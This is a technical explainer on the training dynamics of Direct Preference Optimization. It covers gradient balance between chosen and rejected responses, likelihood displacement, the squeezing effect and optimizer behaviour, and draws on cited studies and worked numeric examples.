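A response's log-probability has a maximum of zero but no minimum, so the rejected response's log-probability can keep falling after the chosen one has little room left to rise. Wang and colleagues describe the basic objective of lowering a response's log-probability as unbounded below, with no target for what the model should write instead. In DPO, only the weight σ(−βΔ) limits the downward push, and it depends on the pair's margin, not on how unlikely any particular token has become.

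The even spread in the table is therefore a best case. A rejected response could lose its 15 nats through a 5 per cent fall in the probability of every token, or through three tokens that each become 148 times less likely. The loss is the same in both cases, but the second changes the model's behaviour much more at those three positions. An uneven spread is also more likely, because tokens with low probability get nearly the full push, while those with probability close to 1 get very little.

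Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* that obviously bad rejected responses cause trouble for this reason in models that handle images and text. They say the problem occurs when σ(βΔ) is between about 0.8 and 0.99, which at a β of 0.1 means margins of 14 to 46 nats. In that range the preference is already clear, but the remaining weight is still large enough for the loss to keep pushing the rejected response down. They weaken the rejected term when the model already finds that response unlikely. Together with a modified SFT stage, this change raised the CIDEr captioning score on COCO images from 136.9 with ordinary DPO to 142.6. The higher score is indirect evidence, since it does not show how large either term was.

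### Is the gradient unbalanced?

A related and more common claim is that DPO's gradient is far larger for rejected responses than for chosen ones. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) argued from theory that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones, and left experiments to future work. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, express the imbalance as a ratio:

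[∂L/∂π(y_c)] / [∂L/∂π(y_r)] = −π(y_r) / π(y_c)

Here L is the DPO loss, and the ratio arises because the derivative of log π with respect to π is 1/π. *AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the chosen response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, so the gradient for the rejected response is five times as large as the one for the chosen response.

This ratio was derived rather than measured, and it is easy to misread because training changes probabilities only indirectly, by changing parameters, which change logits. An unlikely response's probability moves very little when its logit moves, which cancels the factor of 1/π. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DPO's gradients are balanced with respect to log-probabilities. Ma and colleagues' own first theorem gives equal and opposite changes to the two responses' logits, provided that the logits'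 gradients are similar in size and nearly orthogonal.

Applying that theorem to the example reverses the impression. If whole responses are the options in a single softmax, and a step raises the chosen response's logit by a small amount e and lowers the rejected one's by e, then the chosen probability rises by 0.092e and the rejected one falls by 0.022e, about a quarter as much. The log-probability changes are nearly equal in size, with the chosen one rising by 0.92e and the rejected one falling by 1.08e. The softmax effect also explains why the rejected side changes slightly more.

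*InfoPO* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the gradient becomes extremely large as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, but the same cancellation undermines this claim. *3D-Properties* (2024) also finds an extreme gradient with respect to the rejected probability, but carries the calculation through to the logits and concludes that DPO may not be numerically unstable for a single token.

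Ma and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both report that rebalanced losses produce better models, but neither group measured the sizes of the two terms in a real language model. Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and scored it with separately trained reward and cost models. Their Balanced-DPO raised the helpfulness score from −0.69 to 0.78 and lowered the harm score from −1.94 to −4.13. But Balanced-DPO multiplies the two terms by factors that sum to one, and both factors are close to a half when the responses have similar log-probabilities. That is almost the same as halving β, which may account for part of the gain.

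Chen and colleagues compared AdaDPO with DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct at 16 combinations of learning rate and β. AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in 13 of them, and its best was 48.3 per cent, against 46.4 for DPO. The version they tested increases the weight on the chosen response by a factor of at most two. When they raised that limit to bring the gradients closer to balance, the win rate dropped from 44.2 per cent to 38.4 at a limit of five and 34.9 at ten. A little extra weight on chosen responses seems to help, but the imbalance is probably not the main fault in DPO, since correcting more of it lowered the win rate.

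Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring the two terms separately. They trained models with DPO, collected the final model's responses to held-out prompts, and calculated at earlier checkpoints whether each term's gradient would make those responses more or less likely. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the upward term accounted for most of the movement towards the final responses on prompts similar to the training data, and the downward term had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the upward term at first moved the model towards its final responses while the downward term moved it away, and later the two swapped roles. The two terms can therefore oppose each other for long stretches, and the model's net movement is the difference between them. The experiment did not vary the learning rate, so it does not show whether large steps upset this balance.

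### The loss fixes only a difference

The DPO loss depends on the two responses only through the margin. In the running example, a margin of 30 nats could mean that the chosen response gained 15 nats and the rejected one lost 15, or that the chosen response lost 20 and the rejected one lost 50. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss can therefore improve while both responses become less likely, which shifts probability to responses outside the training data.

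An oversized step can do more lasting damage under a DPO loss than under an SFT loss, because the DPO loss does not penalize some errors that the SFT loss corrects. If a step made both responses 40 nats less likely, the SFT loss on the chosen response would rise by 40 nats in total, and the next few steps would work to reverse the damage. The DPO loss would not change, because the margin would be the same, and nothing in later gradients would specifically restore the lost probability. The DPO loss also contains no term for any other response to the prompt, or for other prompts. A small learning rate limits this kind of damage in the first place.

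The results of Mahadik and colleagues fit this explanation. Across their five Qwen3 models, validation loss (the DPO loss on pairs held out from training) barely predicted how well a model did on tests of its responses, with rank correlations between 0.10 and 0.18. For the smallest model, the run with the lowest validation loss had the worst chat quality. Part of the reason is that losses at different β are not comparable, but even among runs with the same β, the correlation ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on the model and β. A developer who raises the learning rate and watches only the loss may therefore not notice that the model's responses have gotten worse.

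DPO behaves more like SFT when the model under training generates the rejected responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyses this setting with fixed chosen responses. The DPO gradient then comes close to the SFT gradient on the chosen responses, plus a term that penalises divergence from the reference model. This is because ∇log π(y | x) averages to zero over responses y sampled from the current model π, since the probabilities always add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. If all pairs had equal weight, the downward pushes on rejected responses would cancel on average, leaving only the upward pushes on chosen ones.

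This suggests that DPO on fresh samples should tolerate a learning rate closer to that of SFT. Llama 3's recipe fits this prediction, since Meta trained mainly on recent responses from its own models, but Meta also added an SFT loss and made several other changes. A direct test would vary the learning rate with both fresh and old rejected responses and keep everything else the same.

The high learning rates did little harm on the paraphrase task, which has only two sensible labels. Probability taken from the wrong label mostly goes to the right one, so the loss constrains nearly everything that matters.

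### AdamW adjusts slowly when pairs saturate

Saturation should slow training by itself, because the weight on each pair shrinks as its margin grows. AdamW complicates this. Its average of recent gradients, m̂, covers roughly the last ten steps, and its average of squared gradients, v̂, covers roughly the last thousand.

Suppose gradients have been steady for a long time when saturation suddenly cuts them to a tenth of their size. For the next few steps m̂ still contains the old gradients, so the parameters keep moving by the equivalent of about eight extra full-size steps. At a low learning rate, where reaching saturation takes hundreds of steps, eight more make little difference. If a high rate reaches saturation in ten steps, eight more nearly double the distance.

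After that, the steps shrink to about a tenth of their former size, because v̂ still reflects the earlier large gradients. As the weight of those gradients in v̂ decays, AdamW divides by a smaller number and the steps grow back, to 0.16 of full size after 1,000 steps and 0.41 after 3,000. Recovery is faster if saturation comes early, when v̂ has accumulated fewer large gradients. If the gradients drop at step 100, the steps are already back to 0.38 of full size by step 1,000. A high learning rate saturates pairs sooner, so in a run of typical length it also loses more of the protection that saturation offers.

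These figures come from Adam's formulas with b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.999, and they leave out learning-rate decay, which most recipes include. Real pairs saturate at different times, so the change would be more gradual. In a run like that of Qu and colleagues, where the average weight stayed near 0.39, the effect would be small, which suggests that it mainly makes the problem somewhat worse when the learning rate is already too high. Clipping could delay the slowdown further. With a gradient norm of 90, which they measured, and the common clipping limit of 1, saturation would have to shrink the gradient about ninetyfold before AdamW received a smaller one.

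## Why do the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fall?

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one. The loss can still decrease when this happens, because it depends only on the margin between the two. Both probabilities fall because a step that lowers the probability of the rejected response also lowers the probability of responses the model represents similarly, usually including the chosen one. A lower learning rate slows the fall but does not reverse it.

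### Definition and early reports

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses from its starting value. The definition mentions only chosen responses, but if the log-probability of a chosen response falls while the margin grows, that of the rejected response must have fallen further.

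Practitioners noticed the effect within months of DPO's release. *3D-Properties* credits the observation to Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, in 2023. Early in 2024, Pal and colleagues reported it in *Smaug* and linked it to pairs that differ in only a few words. Pang, Yuan and colleagues then reported it in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), after training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on school mathematics problems. The log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during DPO, and fell more if the model had first been trained on those solutions with SFT. Their learning rate was 7 × 10⁻⁷, close to Zephyr's, so too high a rate alone does not explain the fall.

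*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives figures for an extreme run of 1,000 epochs on only 100 pairs with GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model. The table shows average log-probabilities in nats.

| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61 nats and that of the rejected ones by 178, so the margin grew by 117 nats and the loss improved throughout. Nobody would train for that long in practice, but more than half of the drop for the chosen responses came in the first 100 epochs.

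The effect also appears in pairs that the model never trained on. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many language models, judged by GPT-4. The average log-probability of chosen responses fell on the test set too. *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that both probabilities also fall in InternVL3, a family of models that handle images and text.

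### One small step on a single pair

A short calculation shows when a DPO step lowers the chosen response. Let s_c be the gradient of log π(y_c | x) and s_r the gradient of log π(y_r | x). A plain gradient step on the pair changes the parameters by η(s_c − s_r), where η = αβσ(−βΔ) combines the learning rate, beta and the pair's weight. If the step is small, the change in any log-probability is the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the parameters:

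change in log π(y_c | x) ≈ η(‖s_c‖² − s_c · s_r)

change in log π(y_r | x) ≈ η(s_c · s_r − ‖s_r‖²)

change in Δ ≈ η‖s_c − s_r‖²

The inner product s_c · s_r multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the results. It is positive if a change that raises one log-probability tends to raise the other. The notation ‖s‖ means the length of a gradient.

The change in Δ is a squared length, so the margin grows unless the two gradients are identical. The chosen response nevertheless falls whenever s_c · s_r is greater than ‖s_c‖². Since s_c · s_r equals ρ‖s_c‖‖s_r‖, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, this condition is the same as

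ρ‖s_r‖ > ‖s_c‖

A cosine is never more than 1, so the chosen response's log-probability can fall only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. The rejected response's log-probability then falls even more. If ρ‖s_c‖ is greater than ‖s_r‖, both log-probabilities rise. The table gives the rates of change, in units of η, for four combinations.

| Length of s_c | Length of s_r | Cosine | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
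|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −1.50 | +1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.35 | −0.90 | +0.55 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.90 | +0.35 | +0.55 |

If the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities have lengths of 1 and 1.5 and the cosine between them is 0.9, their inner product is 1 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. The chosen log-probability then changes at a rate of 1 − 1.35 = −0.35 and the rejected one at 1.35 − 2.25 = −0.90, so the margin grows at 0.55. If these rates held until the running example reached a margin of 30 nats, the chosen log-probability would fall by 19 nats and the rejected one by 49.

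*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives such conditions for a broad family of losses and calls the effect gradient entanglement. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dynamics in continuous time and allows the loss to weight the two responses differently. DPO weights them equally, so the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely only if the ratio ‖s_r‖/‖s_c‖ lies between ρ and 1/ρ. When the cosine ρ is 0.5, this range runs from 0.5 to 2. At 0.9 it runs only from 0.9 to 1.11, so a rejected gradient just 12 per cent longer than the chosen one makes the chosen response less likely.

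The learning rate and beta appear only in η, which multiplies all three changes by the same number. For small steps, they therefore affect how fast the two probabilities fall, but not whether they fall or how much log-probability the chosen response loses for each nat of margin gained. Razin and colleagues found that displacement occurs even in the limit of infinitely small steps.

Real training departs from this calculation in two ways. AdamW rescales the update for each parameter, which changes the effective lengths of the gradients and the angle between them. Each batch also contains other pairs whose gradients change this pair's log-probabilities, so one pair's margin can shrink while the average margin grows. Chen, Wu and colleagues offer their equations as a guide to the direction of change, not as a prediction of exact curves.

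### How often real pairs meet the condition

The gradients of the chosen and rejected responses, s_c and s_r, usually point in broadly similar directions. Yang and colleagues computed them for an SFT version of Llama 3 8B on the UltraFeedback test set and found a positive inner product in 71.4 per cent of pairs. A plain gradient step on a single pair lowers the probability of its chosen response only if the inner product exceeds ‖s_c‖², so this would happen in at most 71.4 per cent of pairs. The rejected response's rate of change, s_c · s_r − ‖s_r‖², was negative in 81.7 per cent of pairs. In nearly a fifth of pairs, a step on that pair alone would have made the rejected response more likely.

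Chen, Wu and colleagues also measured positive cosines during training, and DPO frequently lowered both responses in their runs on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

The effect is stronger when the two responses in a pair are very similar. *ChainPrune* (2026) compares preference losses for shortening language models' reasoning, using pairs in which both responses came from the reference model and the chosen one was always shorter. Both probabilities fell in 75.4 per cent of the 1,000 pairs tracked during DPO training, and both rose in 21.2 per cent. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, in only 3.4 per cent.

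Displacement can occur even with one-token responses and a single training prompt. In each run, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train a model on one prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

Both probabilities can fall because all of a model's logits depend on shared parameters. An update that raises the chosen token's logit and lowers the rejected token's also changes many others, and some of them can rise more than the chosen token's. If training could adjust each logit separately, the same update would always make the chosen token more likely.

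### Samples from the reference model become less likely on average

Rafailov and colleagues gave a different explanation in *From r to Q* (2024), one that does not involve gradients. If y is a random response from the reference model, then

average of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This KL divergence averages over responses from the reference model, whereas the one in the RLHF objective averages over responses from the model being trained. It is positive whenever the two models differ, so any change from the reference model's distribution lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's own responses.

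Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The log-probability of the first rises by 0.59 nats and that of the second falls by 1.61, so the average falls by 0.51. This happens because probabilities must add up to 1, and lowering a probability changes its logarithm more than raising it by the same amount.

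The identity covers all of the reference model's responses, not chosen ones in particular. *From r to Q* reaches a conclusion about chosen responses by relying on the common practice of running SFT on them first. If SFT makes the reference model's output resemble the chosen responses, their average log-probability has to fall. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) overstates this as a proof that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses.

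The argument has a gap because the identity holds for fresh samples, but a model can memorise the responses it trains on. In Pang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, adding an SFT term to the DPO loss raised the log-probability of the chosen training solutions, even when the model had already gone through a round of SFT on them. The identity holds for any loss, so these solutions cannot have behaved like fresh samples from the reference model.

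The conclusion also changes if both responses in a pair are fresh samples from the reference model and the preference label is added afterwards. The average log-probability across chosen and rejected responses must then fall by the KL divergence, but the average for chosen responses can still rise, because it changes by minus the KL divergence plus half the average margin. With a divergence of 5 nats and an average margin of 8, chosen responses lose 1 nat on average and rejected ones lose 9. If the margin is 12, chosen responses gain 1 nat and rejected ones lose 11.

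Several experiments test this argument's implication that the origin of the responses matters. *From r to Q* compares DPO with and without prior SFT, using a Pythia model and Reddit summaries. The implicit rewards of both responses declined after SFT, but those of the chosen responses stayed above zero without it. Razin and colleagues varied the source of the pairs when they trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Chosen responses became less likely when the models had written the pairs themselves, and more likely when the pairs came from a diverse set of other models. *AIPO* (2024) also reports falling log-probabilities for self-generated responses, in a run that improved the model's performance.

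All of this fits the KL argument, but most of it also fits the gradient condition. SFT on the chosen responses makes their tokens more certain, which shortens s_c and makes the condition easier to meet. In the refusal experiment, more than 70 per cent of the self-generated pairs were two refusals, which made the responses unusually similar, so the experiment changed both the source of the responses and their similarity.

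Two other results from Razin and colleagues favour the gradient explanation, since neither follows from the KL argument alone. Displacement in the single-token experiments also occurred in base models that had not gone through SFT. When they trained on subsets of UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models, the probabilities of chosen responses fell if the model represented the chosen and rejected responses as similar, and rose if it represented them as dissimilar.

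The two effects also grow at different rates. For small parameter changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the average fall in log-probability among fresh samples, while the inner-product effect only doubles. An immediate fall in chosen log-probability is therefore more likely to come from entangled gradients, and the KL effect matters more as the model moves further from the reference.

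### Similar, longer and unlikely rejected responses make the fall worse

Similar responses tend to have similar gradients, and when the cosine between the gradients is high, it is hard to raise the chosen response's probability while lowering the rejected one's. Yang and colleagues found an UltraFeedback pair in which both responses state that Dan took a coke from the cooler, and the chosen one only adds that Dan is the protagonist. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives that one DPO step can lower the chosen response's probability if the two responses are similar, and that the outcome also depends on their initial probabilities.

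However, shared wording is a poor measure of this kind of similarity. Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, the measure suggested in *Smaug*, and trained on 512 pairs at each of several levels. The probabilities of chosen responses rose at almost every level and fell only slightly at the others. The CHES score, which is based on the model's internal representations, ranked the subsets correctly.

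Part of the reason may be the words that both responses share after they first differ. Before that point, each token has the same context in both responses, so its two gradients are identical and cancel out of the update. A word shared after that point has a different context in each response, so its gradients are similar but not identical. Huang and colleagues attribute the joint fall in models that handle images to such words, because both responses often name the same objects correctly. Making a correct name less likely in the rejected response then also makes it less likely in the chosen one.

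The length of the rejected response matters because a response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. If the token gradients were unrelated, the size of the sum would grow with the square root of the number of tokens, so a rejected response of 675 tokens would have a gradient 1.5 times as large as that of a chosen response of 300 tokens. If the token gradients all pointed the same way, 450 tokens would be enough. Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected response was often the longer one in the pairs most prone to displacement. The chosen responses in the *ChainPrune* comparison were always shorter than the rejected ones, which may help explain why the probabilities of so many of them fell.

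Unlikely rejected responses also tend to have larger gradients than likely ones of the same length, because the gradient on a token's own logit is larger when the token is less likely.

This imbalance can develop during training even if it is absent at the start. As the chosen response becomes more likely, its gradient shrinks, while the rejected response's gradient grows. *3D-Properties* reports a matching pattern in a toy experiment, where a small network learned to choose among ten responses to each of four prompts. The probability of the chosen responses first rose, then fell as that of the rejected ones approached zero. The decline was relatively mild when both kinds of response started at a probability of 0.12, which represented responses the model had written itself. A starting probability of 0.02 represented responses from elsewhere.

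Once the chosen response's probability starts to fall, its gradient grows again, which should slow the fall. The GPT-2 figures are consistent with this. In the first 100 epochs, the chosen responses lost 44 nats of log-probability for every 100 that the rejected ones lost, and in the remaining 900 epochs they lost 27 for every 100.

When the model writes its own rejected responses, it assigns them higher probability, which shortens their gradients, but they can also be more similar to the chosen responses, which raises the cosine. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the models usually wrote two refusals to the same request, and the effect of this similarity evidently outweighed that of the shorter gradients.

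## Where does the lost probability go, and when is that harmful?

When DPO makes both responses in a pair less likely, much of the lost probability goes to whatever the model already considered most likely. Some can go to outputs with a quite different meaning, especially if the chosen and rejected responses are similar. This is harmful if the outputs that gain probability are worse than the chosen response, but not if they are as good, such as rewordings of it. In one experiment, DPO on pairs meant to teach refusal more than halved the rate at which a model refused unsafe requests.

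### How one update changes other responses

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied how a training step on one example changes a model's predictions elsewhere. For a small step with learning rate α, they split the change into three factors:

change in log π(· | o) ≈ −α · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

Here u is the context the model trains on (a prompt and the tokens so far), and o is another context where we observe the effect.

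- G(u) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at u. It sets the size and direction of the push.
- K(o, u), called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a parameter change that moves the logits at u also moves those at o.
- A(o) converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, by subtracting the probability-weighted average change.

In SFT, G(u) is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. DPO adds a similar term with the opposite sign for the rejected response.

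Ren and Sutherland illustrated K with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, because the network processes the two digits similarly. When they ran SFT on language models, rewordings of the chosen response also became slightly more likely at first, even though the models never trained on them. These rewordings then became less likely as the chosen response took up more of the probability. Random strings of words, which have little in common with the chosen response, became less likely throughout.

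### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of an unlikely token can also lower the probability of nearly every other token, except the one that was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and analysed it in a simple classifier with a softmax output, where only the final layer learns.

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 to tokens A, B, C and D at a position in the rejected response where the actual token is D. The chosen response has no position with the same context. A downward step of size s on D's log-probability lowers D's logit by s(1 − p_D) and raises every other token i's logit by s·pᵢ. The step size s combines the learning rate, the pair's weight and the squared length of the model's internal features. If s is 5, D's logit falls by 4.75, while those of A, B and C rise by 3, 1.25 and 0.5.

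| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After pushing D down | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00003 |
| If D were simply deleted | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0 |
| After pushing A down instead | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.054 |

Deleting D would leave the other three tokens in their old proportions. The gradient step instead raises A's probability by 0.32. D's probability was only 0.05, so most of the increase comes from B and C.

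For a small step, the same update gives a simple test of which tokens gain. If r is the rejected token, another token i becomes more likely only if

pᵢ > Σⱼ pⱼ² − p_r

In the example, the threshold is 0.435 − 0.05 = 0.385, and only A exceeds it. If all tokens were equally likely, the threshold would be zero and every token except the rejected one would gain. Squeezing is worst when a confident model trains on an unlikely rejected token, because confidence increases the sum of squares and the unlikely token subtracts little from it. Ren and Sutherland reached the same conclusions by analysing these cases separately.

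Pushing down A, the most likely token, makes all the others more likely. This is closer to what happens when the model generated the rejected response itself, since its samples consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability. Ren and Sutherland showed the same contrast with 50 classes. When they pushed down the most likely class, its probability went mainly to three others that were also fairly likely. When they pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001, only the top class gained, and those same three lost a lot of probability. The effect was more obvious with 1,000 classes, and a language model's vocabulary usually has more than 50,000 tokens.

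A higher learning rate strengthens the squeezing in each update, but a lower one does not prevent it. In the four-token example, five steps of size 1 take A to 0.98, further than one step of size 5 does. A's logit rises in proportion to its probability, so with smaller steps each gain makes the next one larger.

### Why the chosen token needs a different context to fall

The four-token example leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. Suppose C is the chosen token and competes with D at the same position. Together, the two gradients raise C's logit by s, lower D's by s, and leave the logits of A and B unchanged. If s is 1, C's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.24 and A's falls from 0.60 to 0.53.

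Razin and colleagues proved that the chosen token can never become less likely in this situation if the model's internal features stay fixed during training. They concluded that squeezing does not fully explain likelihood displacement. Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel in identical contexts but argue that squeezing still dominates where the contexts differ.

Most positions in long responses are of the latter kind, because every token after the first difference has different text before it. If the two 300-token responses in the running example differ from the first token, training pushes down the other 299 rejected tokens with no chosen token in the same context to offset the push. These pushes can affect the chosen response only through shared parameters, which K represents, so whether the chosen response's probability falls still depends on the inner product of the two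 responses' gradients.

### Squeezing in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 examples from UltraFeedback or Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between an assistant's replies. During training they tracked 14 kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including rewordings, answers to other questions and shuffled words.

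All of these kinds of response lost probability during DPO, although the chosen ones sometimes gained some briefly first. Rewordings of chosen responses fell more slowly than rewordings of rejected ones, so the model had learned something general about the preference. To find where the lost probability went, Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in each chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 nats over eight epochs. For comparison, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose from −130 to −90 during SFT.

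Squeezing reinforces the tokens that were already most likely before preference training, even if they are poor choices that nobody preferred. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO, since a model that is very confident at each step falls into repetition more easily.

They also ran both stages at the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is normal for DPO. Most responses still lost probability much faster during DPO than during SFT. The decline was even faster after ten epochs of SFT instead of one. This fits the theory, because longer SFT makes the model more confident and leaves the rejected responses less likely.

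If unlikely rejected responses cause the squeezing, making them more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tried this by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses. The total for the most likely tokens then dropped at the start of DPO and rose more slowly afterwards. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47 per cent of comparisons against one with ordinary SFT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude 3. After six epochs, these figures had fallen to 67 and 54 per cent.

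Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, later got less favourable results when they tested the method on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. Chosen responses lost 12.2 nats, compared with 11.9 under ordinary DPO. Unrelated responses lost 20.3 nats instead of 27.6, but the margin also grew less, by 8.9 nats instead of 14.5. Per nat of margin, both kinds of response lost more under the extended method than under ordinary DPO. The extended method may therefore appear to protect unrelated responses only because the model separated the pairs less.

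### Responses that were already unlikely

Mouiche and Bahi found that the damage from ordinary DPO extends beyond the training pairs. They used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and compared each log-probability with its value after SFT.

| Output | Change in log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|
| Most likely tokens | +5.85 |
| Chosen responses | −11.90 |
| Rejected responses | −26.35 |
| Unrelated responses | −27.55 |

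Unrelated responses lost slightly more probability than the rejected ones, although DPO never pushed them down directly. Mouiche and Bahi call the severe suppression of already unlikely responses "valley collapse". They reproduced it in a simple classifier, and they propose weakening the push on a rejected response once it becomes very unlikely.

The model would practically never generate a response with a log-probability of −150 nats, so losing another 27 nats makes no visible difference by itself. The loss matters more as a sign that training is also moving probability away from plausible alternatives at individual positions, as it did with B and C in the four-token example. Mouiche and Bahi also trained for a long time, running five or six epochs of 1,250 updates each (5,000 pairs in batches of four). Even so, the most likely tokens gained only about 6 nats, against 50 in Ren and Sutherland's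 experiment, so the amount of concentration varies between runs.

*SPS* (2026) extends the squeezing argument from single tokens to whole responses in reinforcement learning, where penalising unlikely responses can concentrate probability on the most likely one and reduce exploration. The extension depends on how training changes the other responses' scores. If training lowered only one response's score, the probabilities of all the others would rise by the same factor.

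### Why training on similar answers can favour the opposite one

Squeezing predicts that the most likely outputs gain probability, but does not explain why training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Razin and colleagues explain this using the vectors that determine a model's logits. The network turns each context into a vector h, its hidden embedding. Each token z has a vector W_z, its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product W_z · h.

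To make the mathematics tractable, the analysis treats the hidden embedding of every context as a separate parameter that training can change freely. This *unconstrained features* assumption ignores the network that computes the embeddings, so different contexts affect one another only through the unembeddings. The analysis also assumes an extremely small learning rate, so none of the derived effects come from overshooting.

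For a single prompt with one-token responses c (chosen) and r (rejected), they proved that the chosen token's log-probability is pushed down more strongly the larger this quantity is:

W_c · W_r + Σ_z π(z | x) · W_z · (W_c − W_r)

The sum covers all tokens other than c and r. The first term is large if c and r have similar unembeddings. The second is large if other likely tokens have unembeddings that point in the direction of W_c − W_r.

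A second theorem shows that, among the other tokens, those with the largest inner product with W_c − W_r gain the most log-probability. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. The first coordinate represents negation and the second represents short everyday answers. The chosen token "No" is (1, 1), the rejected token "Never" is (2, 0), and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Then W_c − W_r is (−1, 1), whose inner product with "Yes" is 2 and with "No" is 0. Subtracting "Never" more than cancels the negation in "No", so the difference favours "Yes". The chosen token also benefits directly from the change to its own unembedding, so "No" does not have to fall, but "Yes" can gain at its expense.

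In the models tested, most of W_c − W_r was orthogonal to W_c, so a step along W_c − W_r mostly promotes features unrelated to the chosen token.

### Training on a single prompt

Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen one, and *catastrophic* if they are substantially worse. Both kinds occurred in their single-prompt runs, where the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. Each run lasted 100 steps, with a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two points in a run, averaged over runs with different prompts.

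| Model | Chosen / rejected | Largest fall | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
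| Llama 3 8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The variants differ only in capital letters or a leading space, which make them separate tokens. The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama 3 8B, was harmless because the model still answered yes. Tokens with a different meaning gained probability only when the chosen and rejected tokens were similar in meaning.

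The harmful gains were also temporary. In OLMo, training on "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by an average of 0.40 after five steps, but by step 25 the tokens that gained most were variants of "no". In the other two harmful cases, tokens with the wrong meaning were among the three biggest gainers after five steps but not after 25 or 100. This is only partly reassuring, because most DPO recipes train on each pair only one to three times and may stop while these gains are still present.

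Learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave similar results. Razin and colleagues also discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step, to rule out unstable training as the cause.

### The CHES score

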